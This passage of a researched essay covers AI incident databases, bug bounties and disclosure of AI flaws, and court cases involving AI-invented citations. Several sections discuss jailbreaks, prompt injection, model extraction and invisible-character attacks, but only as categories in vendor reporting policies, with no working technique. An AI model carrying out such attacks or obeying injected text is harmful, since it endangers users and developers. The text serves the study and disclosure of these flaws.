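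*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the submission process. Anyone can submit an article through a web form by entering its web address, title, author, date and full text. The submitter removes ads and menus but otherwise leaves the text unaltered, because the database also serves as an archive of evidence. The submitter then marks the submission as an incident or an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has not yet happened or come to light. If the event is new to the database, the submitter leaves the incident number blank.

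An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. An incident must involve a specific event, an AI system, and either a near miss or harm beyond ordinary annoyance. It must also meet a "but-for" test, meaning that the same harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. Green's case easily qualifies because the appointment is a specific event, the scribe produced the claim, and a false record of drug use could affect how other doctors treat her. A chatbot's wrong answer usually would not qualify if nobody relied on it.

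Next the editor searches for the same event under other names. In the AIID, a report is a piece of evidence and an incident is the editors' short account of an event, so one incident can have many reports. If a second outlet covered Green's story or a regulator investigated it, the editor would attach the new document to incident 1695 instead of opening another entry.

The editor also writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. In its headline, ABC described the patient as "devastated" by the error. The AIID's title leaves out the emotion and specifies the false claim that Green used psychedelic mushrooms. It also includes the word "Reportedly", because the editors record allegations without ruling on them. The editor then tags the developer, the organisation that used the system, the people harmed and the system itself. If the sources don't name the scribe's maker, the editor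 must not guess it from which products are popular. Editors usually tag private victims by group, but they may name people who have gone public, as Green did.

An editor told the AI Incident Database blog that it can take a long time to find out when a harm first occurred and who developed the system. Some articles also describe several harms.

### What the editors found hard

In 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) uses them to show where this procedure fails.

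Some incidents are hard to date and count. Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. It also isn't clear whether the scandal is one incident or one for every family, so it could add one or thousands to a count of AI incidents in the Netherlands.

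Repeated events are also hard to record. The AIID has separate entries for individual Tesla crashes, but also a single entry for a US regulator's investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, because the available reports often lack the technical details needed to tell one crash from another. The problem is worse with widely used chatbots. If a chatbot with 10 million users harms 1 in 10,000 of them in much the same way, the database might hold one of those 1,000 harms or none. In 2022 the AIID's staff proposed a lighter type of entry, the "variant", for a new event that involves the same system as an existing incident and has similar causes and harm.

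Other harms are spread so thinly that no single victim stands out. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result of the US election. Paeth and colleagues were unsure whether any individual viewer had been harmed, but they saw a danger to society. They included such cases but admitted they were the hardest to analyse and compare.

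All of these involve uncertain facts. Editors lack some facts, such as the exact version of a model, because the company hasn't published them. Others are permanently lost, perhaps because the system kept no logs. No one can directly observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues argued that this should not deter anyone from reporting incidents, since aviation and cybersecurity also report them under uncertainty. The comparison with aviation is imperfect, because air accident investigators can examine the wreckage, while AIID editors can only read reports of an incident.

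### What changed by 2026

The guide that Atherton and McGregor published on 1 October 2026 gives rules for several of these questions. Editors date an incident by the day of the event if they can, then by the first known harm in a longer episode, then by the date of a lawsuit or investigation, and by the publication date only as a last resort. Editors can therefore date the Dutch scandal, though a timeline will still show years of harm as a single point.

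Editors may now create one entry for a coordinated campaign and another for a single event within it, if each is useful on its own. One disinformation operation can therefore appear twice, so anyone counting incidents has to follow the links between entries to avoid double-counting.

The treatment of society-wide harm seems to have become stricter. Under the guide, editors should file a study as an issue if it reports a statistical pattern without identifiable events. YouTube's election videos might well be filed as an issue today. The rule makes incidents easier to compare, but a researcher who downloads only the incidents will miss some of the harms that Paeth and colleagues thought most pressing.

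The AIID's staff also wanted to collect official responses from companies, and the guide's definition of a response has widened. In 2022 the staff defined one as a public statement from the organisation allegedly responsible. The 2026 definition covers any concrete action that follows from the incident, including a court order, a refund or a new law.

### Whose harms reach the database

Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded the database in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They found that its sources were almost exclusively English-language media reports. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, and somebody then has to notice the article and submit it. Most submitters had sent in only one report, while a handful had sent in hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors.

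The interests of a few people can shape the record. Richards and colleagues counted seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and noted that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. Something similar may have happened in September 2026, when two cases involving Flock Safety licence-plate readers entered the database within days of each other, probably because somebody was looking for Flock cases. Incident 1690 concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used the readers to monitor his estranged wife, and incident 1697 concerns a Californian officer who used them to track a woman he was seeing. The news station KWCH had reported the Kansas arrest in October 2022, but a chart by date of entry would make police misuse of plate readers look like a new problem in 2026.

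The number of reports attached to an incident is also a poor measure of how much attention it received. The number ranged from 1 to 58. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped adding articles when new ones were no longer interesting or when they ran out of time.

Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and they advise editors to search local outlets and other languages when they can. Of the five latest incidents on the front page in September 2026, three came from the United States, one from Australia and one from Switzerland. Five entries are too few to measure this bias, but they are consistent with it. The source for the Swiss case was in German, so the editors do sometimes look beyond English.

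Atherton and McGregor also warn that the database may miss harms that occur inside private organisations, affect marginalised groups or come from ordinary administration. Robodebt, an administrative harm, became famous partly because its victims campaigned. A similar scheme without a campaign might never lead to the article an editor needs to record it. Slow harms are also harder to include because an incident must involve a specific event.

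Richards and colleagues found that 35 percent of incidents involved one of 16 large technology companies, and that 41 of them were Tesla crashes. The database does not count users or miles driven, so it cannot be used alone to calculate rates of harm. Company totals can also change without a new incident when editors merge two names for the same company.

### Who responds to a recorded harm

Richards and colleagues accepted that the AIID had not met its original aim of helping engineers avoid repeating mistakes, because news articles contain too little technical detail. They thought it more useful as a record of who responded to a harm and how. Its editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents as responses. Only 5 were official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer, and none appeared to have been submitted by the company itself, although the project had invited companies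 to contribute and needed their cooperation.

The rest were mostly reactions from victims, officials and others. When fake nude images of female pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023, the AIID's editors attached 21 such reports, covering parents' letters, a police investigation and lawmakers' promises of new laws.

The study's most surprising claim is that companies are no more likely to be held to account when they are publicly identified. Incidents in which the same known organisation built and used the system made up 45 percent of the database but 33 percent of the incidents with responses. Only 48 incidents had responses, so this means about 16 where one would expect 22, a gap that could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that incidents with no known developer or deployer receive more responses than expected. These incidents, 80 percent of them involving deepfakes,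 made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with responses, or about 14 where one would expect 4 or 5. That probably reflects public anger about deepfakes, and perhaps also what the editors chose to tag.

Richards and colleagues also suggested that companies treat harmed organisations better than harmed users. When its chatbot Tay produced racist output in 2016, Microsoft responded with a blog post, but when it harmed an organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month. The researchers rightly called this evidence tentative, since it rests on very few cases.

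### Sorting incidents with a language model

The AIID's editors describe each event but do not systematically rate how bad it was. Outside groups have designed severity labels, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) found that most records still lacked them. Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, built a tool that uses a language model to apply the labels, now called the MIT AI Incident Tracker.

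Mylius (2025) explained in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the tool first has the model summarise the reports and sort the incident by type of risk. The model then rates severity from the extracted harms alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. From spot checks, he estimated that the severity ratings of about 20 percent of incidents might differ from a human's by one or two points. On the tracker's present five-level scale, two points can separate "catastrophic" from the middle level.

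A small test suggests that human classifications are not a very reliable standard either. In MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On the EU question, four of the eight language models did worse than chance against the labels the reviewers later agreed on. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the model Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human reviewers' agreement on all five classifications.

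This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tested the rewritten instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to rewrite them. They acknowledge this and plan to hold back other cases for a later check. The comparison probably also makes the models look better than they are. Reviewers who discuss a case tend to correct each other's mistakes, so anyone should find it easier to agree with their joint verdict than with one reviewer working alone. Two experts agreed only at 0.31, so a model that does as well can still be wrong fairly often.

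According to its own notes, the MIT AI Incident Tracker inherits the AIID's gaps. Rating individual incidents also cannot capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses, according to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*. A chart from the tracker can therefore look more exact than the articles behind it. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have both used the tracker's output to describe trends.

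### AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a March 2024 CSET report by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, identified five AI incident databases. The one most similar to the AIID is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Pownall, who contributed a list to the AIID, founded it. Like the AIID, AIAAIC takes public submissions, has editors review them and makes its data free.

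AIAAIC and the AIID differ mainly in scope. AIAAIC also covers controversies and automated systems that may not count as AI. Robodebt's division by 26 easily falls within that scope, but under the AIID's definition an editor would have to argue that the system did something associated with human intelligence. General criticism of a product without an identifiable harm does not qualify as an AIID incident, but AIAAIC may well include it as a controversy. AIAAIC probably does not correct the AIID's bias towards news, since it also draws mainly on the general and trade press.

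The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The software scans news articles, groups those that seem to concern the same event and classifies them. Because nobody has to submit anything, the monitor does not depend on what a few volunteers find interesting. It can also be much faster than the AIID, which added Green's story five weeks after ABC published it.

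But the software must then make the decisions that Paeth and colleagues found hard for people. It may count one case as two incidents if two newspapers describe it differently, or include a story in which AI is only in the background. The monitor removes the bias of submitters but keeps that of the press, and it cannot find harms that no journalist has covered.

The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident is narrower than the AIID's in that it requires actual harm. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must directly or indirectly harm people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The AIID counts near misses as incidents, so it lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights without hitting anyone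 as incident 8. The OECD would presumably call this a hazard. Incident totals from the OECD and the AIID are therefore not comparable, even for the same year.

### Grants, hosting costs and sponsors

The AIID has depended heavily on grants. The Waking Up Foundation gave the Collaborative $550,000 in 2022, according to Granted AI's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $100,000. The $550,000 is roughly what Risk Based Security seems to have spent on its vulnerability database in a year. CSET wrote that AI incident databases in general rely on volunteers to enter data and on inconsistent donations.

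The database's founder reported in *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) that it had more than 400,000 active users in 2025. In November of that year, visitors downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times, or about 2,700 times a day, and he suspected that some of them were AI agents. In December, traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free, and hosting costs jumped.

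McGregor did not think charities were suited to paying for maintenance, so he turned to the governance, risk and compliance industry, which sells companies software and advice for managing risks and following rules. Under a one-year trial, a limited number of sponsors would get early and guaranteed access to data, opportunities to promote their brands and "direct input into the development of the database". The first sponsor, Trustible, sells software for managing AI and planned to build the AIID's data into its product (Trustible, 2026).

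A sponsor that sells protection against AI incidents benefits if the incidents look numerous and alarming, and if the database's categories match the features of its product. Its customers are companies that use AI and may appear in the database themselves, so they might prefer a softer description or a later entry. Early access also gives paying companies a head start over the public whose submissions built the record.

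McGregor presented the close relationship as the purpose of the scheme. He wrote that this was why the Collaborative was built as a "collaborative" of organisations. He also wrote that he wanted the compliance industry to thrive, and that people who learn about a problem from the database then need solutions. He said all contributions go towards the data, hosting, software, methods and new projects. He limited the trial to independent safety and compliance organisations, which should keep out the large AI developers whose failures the database records.

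These points show where the money goes, but not what would happen if a sponsor wanted an entry changed. McGregor did not specify whether "direct input" means suggesting search features or influencing which events qualify, and the difference is important. The best current safeguard is probably the published guide, since outsiders can check entries against its rules and compare successive copies of the database. A written rule barring sponsors from decisions about individual incidents would be stronger.

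McGregor does have a practical argument. OSVDB never found enough paying users while its data was free, and the AIID is trying to find them without a paywall. He also noticed that a Google search for the site's own address returned a first page full of adverts, so companies were already paying Google to reach the AIID's audience.

### The claim to have shaped standards

In the same appeal, McGregor wrote that the AIID's research had informed national and intergovernmental standards, though he did not name any, and that the database was the "foundational dataset" for the meaning of "AI incident".

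There is reasonable evidence that the database has informed official work on AI harms. Paeth and colleagues wrote that they had contributed to intergovernmental work on defining an incident and had advised governments as experts. NIST's 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI lists the database in its references, along with an article on deepfakes that Atherton had published there. CSET's recommendations for incident reporting are less independent evidence, because Frase, who co-wrote them, was affiliated with the Collaborative by 2024 and also co-wrote the paper on lessons for editors.

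"Foundational" is harder to defend. The OECD did not adopt the AIID's definition, and it built its own monitor from news articles. NIST's guidance defines an incident much as the OECD does and notes that public databases decide case by case what to track. The OECD has also influenced the AIID. Paeth and colleagues expected the OECD's word "hazard" to become dominant and planned to bring the AIID's "issues" into line with it, though the October 2026 guide still uses "issue". The AIID probably helped show officials that such a record was possible and gave them examples to consider, but governments chose their own definition.

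Official interest has not produced the reporting that McGregor wants. Incident reporting laws have begun to appear, but in his essay he feared an impasse and suggested that governments start with security incidents involving AI. CERT/CC and CVE have already worked out procedures for that part of the problem.

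## Attempts to apply vulnerability disclosure to AI flaws

The AI Incident Database records harms after they happen or nearly happen. Security researchers try to report a vulnerability before anyone exploits it, and several groups have tried to extend that practice to AI flaws. Disclosure had changed since CERT/CC set its 45-day disclosure deadline in 2000, and by the 2020s many companies paid for reports on terms they wrote themselves.

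### How bug bounties turned disclosure into paid work

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws in a company's products. Netscape started the first widely recognised one after bad press about its web browser's security. According to Sovereign Tech's *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, a study of open-source security, Netscape wanted researchers to stop announcing flaws in public. Google, Facebook and Microsoft later adopted the model. Bugcrowd (2011) and HackerOne (2012) built platforms that run bounties for other organisations. By late 2023 HackerOne had paid more than $300 million for over 400,000 valid reports, or roughly $750 each.

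The company decides which products and kinds of flaw are "in scope" and sets a price range. The hacker usually gets nothing if the report is out of scope or someone else sent the same one first. This keeps the company's costs low, while a hired testing firm charges the same however many flaws it finds. The founder of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said in 2024 that its bounty had found more vulnerabilities than its paid audits, at far lower cost.

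Hackers carry the risk in bug bounty programmes. Ellis and Stevens's *Bounty Everything* draws on interviews with bounty hunters and describes their work as piecework without the job security or access that a company's own security staff have. Programmes decide almost alone whether a flaw counts and what it is worth, so a hacker who disagrees has few ways to object. Katie Moussouris, a former HackerOne executive, told Sovereign Tech's researchers that bounty hunting was "the worst gig economy job", because a ride-hailing driver at least gets paid for an accepted ride.

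A 2020 investigation by the security magazine CSO found that 9,650 HackerOne users had submitted a valid report in 2019, when the company was advertising a community of more than 600,000. That is under 2 percent, though some people hold several accounts and many never use them. Two legal scholars told CSO that bug bounty platforms were probably breaking labour law by treating hackers as independent contractors, which the platforms disputed.

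### Paying for silence

In 2019 the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh found a flaw in Zoom that let websites pull Mac users into a video call with their cameras on. He emailed Zoom on 26 March and gave it 90 days to fix the flaw, according to his timeline, which Santa Clara University reproduces. The next day Zoom offered him a bounty on condition that he never publish, even after a fix, and he declined. Zoom missed the deadline, so he published his findings. Zoom fixed the flaw after a wave of bad press.

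CyberScoop's *Zoom flaw could enable hackers to activate Mac webcams without permission* reported that Zoom's security chief thought the risk was low because users would notice they had joined a meeting and could leave. He may have been right, but the agreement Leitschuh refused would have kept users from judging the risk for themselves.

Some companies also tied secrecy to legal protection. CSO found that PayPal told everyone who discovered a flaw to join its private HackerOne programme and accept its non-disclosure terms. Anyone who reported a flaw another way lost PayPal's promise not to sue. Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder, defended private programmes as a way for companies to start with a few hackers before opening up to everyone. That is reasonable for a company with no experience of outside reports, but it isn't a reason to keep a flaw secret after it is fixed. Moussouris, who co-wrote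 the international standards on disclosure, said compulsory secrecy goes against the process they describe, in which vendors are supposed to publish guidance for users.

Some bug bounty agreements still forbid researchers from ever sharing their findings, Kendra Albert told the USENIX Security conference in 2025 (Schneier, 2025, *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*). Schneier repeated his 2007 point that telling the vendor first is a good idea only "as long as full disclosure is the threat". A permanent silence agreement removes that threat. Bug bounties formalized private reporting and gave many hackers an income, but some dropped the deadline that had made private reporting acceptable to people who would otherwise have posted on Bugtraq.

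### The Algorithmic Justice League's report

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which campaigns against harm from biased AI, wanted to know whether bounties could also uncover that kind of harm. The idea came up when AJL's founder, Joy Buolamwini, met the researcher Camille François at a Rockefeller Foundation centre in Italy, according to the foundation's *A Call for Centering Focus on People Harmed By AI*. The foundation later helped fund the project.

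In January 2022 the group published its findings. Kenway, François and colleagues, in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, had reviewed the literature and interviewed people who ran bounties, including HackerOne's chief executive and the organisers of the Pentagon's programme. They reached five conclusions:

- Companies should prepare to take in reports about social harms. A few already did, such as Rockstar Games, which paid for reports of players wrongly flagged as cheats, but nobody had worked out best practice.
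- A bounty is only one tool. A company also needs staff and procedures to assess reports and act on them, which the report calls "digestive systems".
- People who look for algorithmic harms need shared tools and teaching materials, and the field should not shut out those without a computer science background.
- Organisers have to recruit a diverse group of participants and pay them fairly.
- Outside researchers need legal protection, and some form of public disclosure should be guaranteed. Platforms depend on the companies that hire them, which tends to bend their decisions about publication in those companies' favour.

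The report's case study is a bounty that Twitter ran in 2021 for finding bias in the algorithm that cropped photos in its feed. Bogdan Kulynych won by showing that the algorithm favoured computer-generated faces when he altered them to look slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned.

Photo cropping is a fairly simple case, but it shows why a harm to a group is harder to handle than a software bug. One successful break-in proves that a security hole exists, but one cropped photo can't show whether an algorithm is biased. Suppose someone runs 100 photos, each showing a light-skinned and a dark-skinned person, through a cropping algorithm, and it keeps the light-skinned person in 60 of them. An unbiased algorithm would keep the light-skinned person in 60 or more about 3 percent of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence of bias. Six out of ten would be almost no evidence, because an unbiased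 algorithm would keep the light-skinned person in six or more about 38 percent of the time.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a flaw. The company could set the limit at 55 photos in 100 or at 52, and it could compare people by skin colour, age, disability or any combination. A fix that evens out the results for skin colour may make them less even for age. Twitter could stop cropping photos automatically, but a company whose program screens job applicants still has to choose someone.

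*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a way to improve a model using outside submissions. A participant submits any group of people and a model that predicts better for that group. If the improvement holds up on fresh data, the organisers merge the submitted model into the existing one. Overall error then falls by the group's share of the population times the improvement. For example, if the error rate for 10 percent of the population falls from 30 to 20 percent, the overall rate falls by one percentage point. The method needs a correct answer to measure error against, so it could help with a program that predicts loan defaults but would do little about a chatbot that demeans gay users.

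The people harmed may also not know that an algorithm was involved. The Algorithmic Justice League's *The CRASH Project* gives the example of a teacher who loses a job after an automated assessment, and raises the question of how that person could find out that bias was the cause, let alone prove it. The teacher has only one result as evidence, while a bounty hunter can test a system thousands of times.

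### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied which problems AI companies accepted reports about. They identified 264 vendors from the research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, then looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 36 percent of the vendors. Another 8 percent gave only a contact address, 16 percent accepted reports without paying for them, and 40 percent ran a bug bounty.

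Only 48 vendors mentioned AI problems in their policies. The researchers sorted these passages by theme, and two of them coded a sample of 100 independently with strong agreement. They then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of problem:

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions that the user has no authority to take | 8 | 0 |
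| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (slipping instructions into what a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were much more willing to accept AI flaws that looked like ordinary security holes than complaints about what a model says. If a chatbot leaks another customer's data, for example, it hardly matters whether the attacker used code or a cleverly worded question.

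The vendors' reasons were based on differences between AI and other software. OpenAI wrote that problems with a model's behaviour "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Meta excluded problems that no one could reproduce consistently. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely might be infeasible. These difficulties are real, but Google's point about sessions is weak when a user extracts something dangerous to other people. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, offered a separate channel for such reports, without a reward.

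Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with the AI Incident Database. Of its 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, they linked 320 to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of these, but only 5 percent of all vendors accepted reports about such problems. OpenAI, the company most often linked to misinformation, had declared it "strictly out of scope".

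They also built a classification of AI vulnerabilities from 146 academic articles and checked it against 359 papers from four security conferences. More than half of the papers concerned attacks on models, such as extracting them or corrupting their training data. Academics and vendors therefore had similar priorities, and both gave less attention to the harms that reach the news. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said it wanted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

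The gap between policies and incidents is probably smaller than it looks. A flaw that a company fixes quietly rarely makes the news, so it rarely enters the database. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The coding tool Cursor, for example, has patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI. The researchers also couldn't see private programmes or internal testing. Still, in 2025 most of these companies had no channel for reporting a chatbot's racist answers.

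### Safe harbour

The researcher Shayne Longpre and others had made a broader proposal that March in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted a standard form for AI flaw reports, a shared system for sending reports to every affected company, and company programmes that accept reports of all kinds of flaw and offer a safe harbour to people who test systems in good faith.

A safe harbour protects such researchers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. It matters more for AI than for much other software because the best-known AI models run on their developers' servers. Researchers have to test these models through accounts that the developer can close, whereas they can test a word processor for security flaws on their own computers. Testing AI models also often breaks the terms of use, because researchers can only find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon by asking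 it.

In Piao and colleagues' study, 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI contained some form of safe harbour, against 18 percent of the other policies. Among all vendors, including those with no policy, only about one in five offered one. The wording can also remove much of the protection. PayPal's terms in 2020 let the company decide "in our sole discretion" whether a researcher had followed the rules. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told CSO that such terms were common and gave researchers limited comfort. A safe harbour written into law, or interpreted by an independent body, would protect researchers better.

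### FLARE-AI and the AI Vulnerability Database

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, is meant to provide a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for delivering the reports. They had found that existing forms ranged from 7 fields at OpenAI's bounty to 53 at MITRE's AI threat project, and that only 3 of the 12 systems they compared allowed anonymous reports.

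The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence may itself be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter identifies the system, describes and classifies the flaw, and lists its effects. Only six fields are required. The optional ones include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence, a session number that helps the developer find its own logs, and the reporter's plans for publishing.

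The form has separate questions about how serious the flaw is for one person and for society. A chatbot that flatters its users may do little damage in one conversation but a lot across millions.

The paper includes a sample report about an attack that copied the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The report rates the severity as high and includes a plan to publish within 30 days. A standard form makes reports easier to sort, but they can still be inaccurate. This one tags only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does not appear in the description, so a developer who sorted reports by tag could start with the wrong model.

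FLARE-AI does not store reports. Reporters can download a file and handle the report themselves, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. The software suggests recipients based on the AI system and the type of flaw. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models can fill in one form instead of five. Staff from Google, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database co-wrote the paper, which should help get reports read. However, FLARE-AI does not produce the reports that regulators require.

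Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found before, and their complaints led to changes. The designers added an "unknown" option for people who couldn't identify the model, made contact details optional, and replaced the phrase "real-world", which testers found ambiguous, with a question about whether harm had already occurred. The sessions show that experts could use the form, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, which the paper leaves for future work. The experts came mainly from North America and Europe, and from companies, universities and specialist bodies, so the tests give little evidence of how the form would work for someone like the dismissed teacher.

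The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is one of the places that can receive these reports. It sorts user-submitted cases into security, ethics and performance. It accepts flaws that have not yet hurt anyone, which makes it closer to OSVDB than to the AI Incident Database. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, AVID could publish reports but had no process for passing them on to affected companies. A flaw could therefore be public in AVID without reaching the developer. FLARE-AI is meant to close this gap.

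### What carries over from software

Legal protection carries over best to AI, and AI researchers need it more than most software researchers do. Public credit also carries over easily for professionals, who can build careers on it as Bugtraq's contributors did, but it is less useful to people who were harmed. Rebecca Green, whose AI-written medical notes falsely recorded drug use, presumably wanted correct notes more than recognition.

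Identifiers work when a flaw is clearly defined. A vulnerability that lets a hidden instruction run programs on a user's computer can have a CVE number like any other. But if 100 differently worded prompts get the same forbidden answer out of a model, someone has to decide whether that is one flaw or 100. The security researchers who tried FLARE-AI worried that near-duplicate reports would flood it. An identifier for the behaviour, such as "gives instructions for making this poison", would probably be more useful than one for each prompt.

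Disclosure deadlines can also apply to AI flaws, though a company that cannot repair its model in time may need to add a filter, switch off a feature or warn users instead. Piao and colleagues mention a research team that warned several companies about invisible characters that could mislead their language models. The team got little response, and most of the companies made no fix at the time. A deadline for publication would at least have let customers learn of the problem. Retraining a model may take longer than CERT/CC's 45-day deadline, but CERT/CC already allowed extra time for flaws in the core of an operating system.

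A single patch usually can't fix an AI flaw. A programmer can often close a software hole by changing a few lines, but a developer who trains a model to refuse one request may find that it still answers a rephrased version, or that it now refuses harmless questions. Reports are still useful, and Anthropic has paid for reports of universal jailbreaks, which work across many topics, to improve its safeguards. But these improvements only lower the failure rate, and under a bounty program the company decides what rate is acceptable.

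Responsibility for fixing an AI flaw is also less clear. The same Claude model may reach a user through Anthropic's website, an API or another company's product, and the fault may lie in any of these layers. Software companies face a milder version of this problem. In *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) interviewed 13 managers of bounty programmes and found that the managers had to work out which team owned the faulty product and then persuade that team to act. With AI, the team responsible may work at a different company that never sees the report.

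A reproducible test is the hardest part of vulnerability disclosure to replace for AI flaws. If a jailbreak works 5 percent of the time and the person checking the report tries it 20 times, the chance of seeing it work at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. More than a third of such reports would therefore look false. The developer may also have updated the model without telling anyone. Reporters can address the first problem by stating how many times they tried the jailbreak and how often it worked. At the hacker convention DEF CON in 2024, participants in a public test of an AI system had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes about them. This process takes more work than running an exploit, but it means the company doesn't decide what counts as a flaw.

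## The AI Hallucination Cases database and the courts

Anyone with a legal database can check whether a court case exists, while confirming a jailbreak can take dozens of attempts. Lawyers in many countries cite earlier judgments to support their arguments, and language models sometimes make judgments up, an error called hallucination. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a free public list of court decisions that deal with invented judgments.

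### What gets a case onto the list

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds, or implies, that somebody relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which somebody alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and calls this "a judgment call on my part".

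The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal judge in New York on 22 June 2023. Two lawyers had used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline. When the judge and the airline questioned the cases the lawyers cited, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's entry lists the court, the date, who used AI (a lawyer), the tool (ChatGPT) and the kinds of error (fabricated cases, a false quotation and misrepresented cases). It also lists the outcome, which was a $5,000 fine and an order to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

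The tool field is often less definite. In May 2023 an appeal court in Western Australia found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities. The court wrote that he may have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. Charlotin lists the tool as "Implied", meaning the court inferred AI use without establishing it. "Unidentified" seems to mean that somebody used AI but the court didn't name the product.

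Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted these labels in Charlotin's public download. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, 321 were labelled "Implied" and 145 "Unidentified", and only 117 named a tool. The list is therefore strong evidence that a citation was false but weaker evidence that AI produced it.

### From 121 cases to 2,184

The database held 121 cases in May 2025, according to its own text as copied in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. By December it held 712, about 90 percent of them decided that year, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 when Vaquill looked on 12 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

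Publicity about *Mata* did not stop lawyers from making the same mistake. The programmer Simon Willison recalled in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) that in 2023 he had expected the story to "inoculate" them against it. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October.

However, Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that Charlotin has found a worldwide fall in cases in 2026, which he credits to better models and greater awareness. Both findings could be right if fewer self-represented litigants but more lawyers were caught, or if the numbers peaked early in the year. The database's running total does not show whether cases fell. It grew by about three cases a day between May and December 2025 and by about five a day between May and October 2026, but Charlotin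 also adds older decisions when he hears of them, and five a day may be as many as one person can process.

### Why the total is not an error rate

A fake citation reaches the list only if an opponent or judge spots it, the judge writes about it, the decision becomes public, and Charlotin learns of it. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain fakes that went unnoticed.

Between 2023 and 2025, the rate at which ChatGPT's free model invented legal citations fell by about three quarters, while the number of US database entries involving lawyers rose about fiftyfold. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. Versions of GPT-3.5, the free model in 2023, invented about 25 percent of their citations. The best version from mid-2024 invented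 1.23 percent, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57 percent.

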